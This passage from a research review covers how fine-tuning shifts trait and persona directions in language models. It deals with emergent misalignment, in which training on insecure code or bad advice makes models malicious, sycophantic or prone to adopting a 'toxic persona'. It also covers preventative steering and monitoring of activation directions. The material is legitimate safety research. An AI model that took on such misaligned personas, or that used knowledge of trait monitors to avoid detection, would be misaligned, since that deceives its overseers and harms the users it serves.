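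*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) runs the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then adds the difference to the original model as a steering vector. The researcher doesn't have to guess which trait has changed, but the vector isn't labelled with a trait.

### Predicting a shift from the training data

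Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets built to cause bad traits. Some of the data had no obvious connection with personality. Training on mistaken answers to maths problems, for example, made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. Anthropic reports that changes in a trait after fine-tuning were "strongly correlated" with shifts along that trait's vector.

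Identifying *which* trait shifted is harder because the directions overlap. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared seven directions in several models. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility tended to have positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. A general shift towards bad behaviour would probably change all seven readings, so a higher sycophancy reading doesn't establish that training increased sycophancy in particular.

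Chen and colleagues could also predict the change before training. For each training example, they compared the answer in the dataset with the answer the original model would have given to the same prompt. If a is the mean activation over an answer, the projection difference is

projection difference = average of (a(dataset answer) − a(model's own answer)) · v₀ / ‖v₀‖

Subtracting the model's own answer matters because some questions get flattering replies from any model. Fine-tuning should change the model only to the extent that the training answers are more flattering than its own.

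This measure predicted well which datasets would cause which traits, though the test was fairly easy because Chen and colleagues had designed the datasets to differ. They then tried it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Training on the examples with the highest projection difference produced more of the trait than training on random examples, and training on the lowest usually produced less. The pattern remained after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. According to Anthropic, some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. Someone reading through the data would not have suspected either kind of example.

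These predictions use only the original vector, so they would have failed if fine-tuning routinely scrambled the directions. They could still succeed if fine-tuning rotated the directions by 20 or 30 degrees.

Blank and colleagues tested the shift more directly by steering a teacher model with a known vector and training a student model on the data it generated. Within 1,000 training steps, the student's activations had moved in a direction whose similarity to that vector was above 0.5 for every trait. They trained these students with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds a small set of weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Training all the weights gave a lower similarity, but still above 0.3. Students also moved along random vectors when the teacher had been steered with those. Training apparently moves a model along whatever direction shaped its data, so a shift along the sycophancy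 vector doesn't mean that this vector has a special role in the model.

### Adding a bad trait during training to prevent it

If fine-tuning works by shifting activations along a trait direction, a developer could supply the shift in advance. Chen and colleagues added the vector for the unwanted trait during training, then removed it afterwards. Anthropic compares this method, called preventative steering, to a vaccine.

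Suppose a model's ordinary replies have a sycophancy projection of 2, and training on flattering data would raise it to 5. If the developer adds 3 along the sycophancy vector during training, the activations already fit the data, so training doesn't make the weights more sycophantic. The projection returns to 2 when the vector is removed. If the developer adds only 2, training changes the weights to supply the remaining 1, and the projection is 3 after the vector is removed.

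By the same logic, subtracting the vector during training should backfire. If the developer subtracts 2, training has to shift the model by 5 to reach the same point, and the model ends at 7 once the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), cited in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found something like this. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a bad persona during fine-tuning raised its rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered the rate. They trained only one model in each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

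Anthropic reports that preventative steering kept the bad traits down with little or no loss of accuracy on MMLU, whereas subtracting the vector after training could reduce accuracy. But MMLU tests general knowledge, so it doesn't measure whether steering interfered with what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

The effect of the maths dataset is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

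Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They found the same effect after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused it in the reasoning model o3-mini, which sometimes adopted another persona, such as a "bad boy", in its written reasoning.

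Researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder at GPT-4o's middle layer, with 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, then steered GPT-4o with each one. Of the ten that controlled misalignment best, most concerned sarcasm and fiction. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

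The activity of the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because Wang and colleagues had ranked the features by how much their activity rose in some of the same models. A better test varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but the models didn't give misaligned answers until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature is therefore a sensitive detector of bad data, but a rise in its activity doesn't mean that the model already behaves badly.

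Bad datasets differed in which features they activated. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to strengthen the features for sarcasm, and training on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. Models trained on obvious errors also gave more absurd answers. Fine-tuning seems to move a model along a mixture of directions that depends on the data.

Fine-tuning that misaligns a model also makes some features less active. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found this drop in features for explanation and advice. Strengthening the feature that dropped most brought the misalignment score below 1%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that features for sarcasm, deception and jailbreak personas became more active in four open-weight models, while those for safety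 and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

Wang and colleagues used one set of feature directions for the model before and after training, so they measured movement along those directions, not changes in the directions themselves. They acknowledge this, and say they expected a short fine-tune to leave the representations much the same. They suggest that longer training might need a crosscoder, a related network that learns features from both models together.

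*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) applied such a network to a version of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The feature that mattered most for misalignment was also the closest to the persona vectors, but its cosine similarity with them was only about 0.17. That is well above chance in 3,584 dimensions, though each persona vector accounts for only about 3% of the feature's squared length. Steering with the feature still caused several kinds of misbehaviour. A developer who monitored only the evil vector would therefore see only a small part of the change.

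### Do different bad datasets cause the same shift?

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets converge on similar representations of misalignment. Nadaf tested this independently on three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. He measured how far and in what direction each one's activations had shifted from the original model's. The three shifts scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matched size.

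Random adapters are a weak comparison because the three datasets all consist of harmful advice in much the same format. Three fine-tunes on good advice about the same subjects would show how much of the agreement comes from learning to give advice.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) give a reason to test more varied data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six datasets, gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled. They also sampled ten answers to each of 350 questions and counted the questions with at least one harmful answer.

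| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

All of these models behaved badly, but only half described themselves that way. Nadaf's three fine-tunes cover the same three subjects as the top row, so his 0.90 may hold only for models of that kind. Weckauff and colleagues also report, from a preliminary analysis, that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model. Training could therefore move a model along one direction without moving it along the other, which would explain the bottom three rows.

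Nadaf also tested whether misalignment depends on structure already present before fine-tuning. He ran the original model on the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. He used these differences to build a subspace of a few directions, then removed it from the activations throughout a bad fine-tune. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

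However, the model fine-tuned with the subspace removed also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. Removing the subspace may simply have prevented it from portraying any reckless character. Removing the same subspace only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by 36%, which is less than one would expect if fine-tuning had only shifted the model along these directions. Either the misbehaviour by then also depends on activations outside the subspace, or removing the subspace this late is a weaker intervention. Nadaf's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

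### Doubts about emergent misalignment

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. Its experiments reproduced the effect, but most of the apparent rapid recovery after a few good examples came from the length of the training answers. Once the good and bad answers had similar lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also finds only limited evidence for a stable internal signature.

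Wang and colleagues had also reported that misalignment could be reversed quickly. Training their insecure-code model for 35 steps of four examples each cut misalignment to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice. The experiment would be worth repeating with answers of matched length.

The original control doesn't always work either. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. When the same code was presented as educational, 4.5 to 8.0% were, so the harmless framing did not reduce misalignment. The first training step moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers with the insecure code than with the educational version, but the difference was too small to affect the answers.

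*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its personas distinct. If so, the directions themselves would change, perhaps by moving closer together. The paper suggests tracking the geometry of personas throughout a harmful fine-tune and a harmless one, which would help decide between the two explanations.

### Character training and directions in weights

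Developers can also change a model's personality on purpose, by training an adapter for each trait. An adapter adds a matrix ΔW to one of the model's weight matrices, and a factor s controls its strength:

W′ = W + s ΔW

For an input x, the adapter changes the matrix's output by s ΔW x. This change depends on the input, whereas steering adds the same vector to every activation. The simplest adapter has the form ΔW = a bᵀ, which changes the output by s (b · x) a. The change is always along a, and its size depends on the input's component along b. With a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and s = 1, the input (2, 3) changes the output by 3 along the toy model's warmth axis, and the input (2, 0) doesn't change it. Training could therefore produce an adapter that makes the model warm only when the user is upset.

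One can also treat all of an adapter's weight changes as a single long vector, with billions of entries for an 8-billion-parameter model. The cosine between two such vectors measures how similar the weight changes are, not how similarly the activations moved. For example, if two adapters added the same warmth vector to the activations at different layers, their weight-change vectors would have a cosine of zero.

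In a 2026 project, researchers trained adapters to raise and lower each of the Big Five traits in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote a short description of each desired character, and a teacher model used it to produce preferred and rejected answers for DPO. The models then trained on their own reflections and on conversations with themselves. The researchers ran the full set of tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of its ten adapters changed its target trait more than the others, but each also affected at least one other trait.

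The adapters behaved much like steering vectors. Doubling an adapter strengthened its effect, and reversing the sign of one that raised a trait made it lower the trait. When the researchers combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion, each trait scored about the same as with its own adapter alone. Large combined strengths reduced accuracy on MMLU. The adapters also worked on a blend of weights only a quarter of the way from the base model to the assistant, so they don't depend on the finished assistant's exact weights.

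Some of the effect came from the training procedure rather than the trait. The researchers trained a control adapter with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. It had almost as large an effect as the high-agreeableness adapter on how often the model apologised for mistakes it hadn't made. In weight space, all ten trait adapters shared a component that separated them from the original model. Anyone measuring an adapter's shift along a warmth direction should therefore subtract the shift from a control adapter.

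Adding adapters together is a form of model merging, which researchers also applied to personality-tuned models in 2025. Merging doesn't always preserve the adapters' effects. Nadaf merged four adapters trained on different kinds of bad data, and the merged adapter moved the model towards misaligned answers less than three of the four adapters did on their own. Updates that change the same weights can interfere with one another even if their effects are similar.

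Blocking a direction in the weights also differs from blocking it in the activations. Nadaf had prevented misalignment by blocking a persona subspace in the activations, but removing the same subspace from the weight updates had almost no effect. With this filter, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a direction that describes what a model computes does not necessarily help in choosing which weights to edit.

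These adapter results concern behaviour and weights. One could connect them to trait directions by running the same text through a model with and without its extraversion adapter, measuring the shift along the original extraversion vector, and then extracting the vector again.

### Extracting the directions again

Few studies have compared trait directions before and after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and most of those concern alignment, not personality. In the broadest, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. They then measured directions for seven concepts, including sycophancy, refusal and power-seeking.

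Supervised fine-tuning weakened the internal separation between aligned and misaligned behaviour, even though the training data had nothing to do with these concepts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards preserved the separation. Supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions gave a result in between. Behaviour followed the same pattern, with scores on the alignment tests moving by an average of 5.0 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.5 after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, scores improved about as often as they worsened.

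Elcock and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.95 between changes in representation and changes in behaviour, though some of that correlation may arise only because heavier training changes everything more. However, sycophancy scores moved away from their original level early in supervised fine-tuning and later partly recovered, while the representations kept moving further from where they had started. A model can therefore regain some of its old behaviour without its activations moving back, and a trait vector extracted before training might then measure the model inaccurately.

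Two other results suggest that the directions are hard to change or remove. Weckauff and colleagues trained linear classifiers for harmfulness and self-assessment on the activations of one fine-tuned model, and the classifiers worked well on the other fine-tuned models. The directions therefore can't have rotated very far between fine-tunes, although a classifier can tolerate a moderate rotation. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights so that certain matrices could no longer write to the persona subspace, then extracted the directions again. About 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace he had tried to clear, with cosines near 0.99. The same push as before also brought the misalignment back.

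Sampling error can look like a rotation in any comparison of two extracted directions, including one made before and after fine-tuning. For most behaviours that Braun tested, a vector extracted from 100 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one extracted from 500. Suppose a researcher extracts one vector before fine-tuning and another afterwards, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true direction. If their errors are independent, the researcher could measure a rotation of about 36 degrees even though the true direction hadn't moved.

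Qwen3-8B's base and assistant vectors differ by 16 degrees, including any effect of a change in prompt format. If all of post-training turned the typical concept direction by no more than that, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad advice would probably turn it less. But post-training covers many subjects, while a harmful dataset repeatedly trains a few traits, so the directions for those traits could turn further than average.
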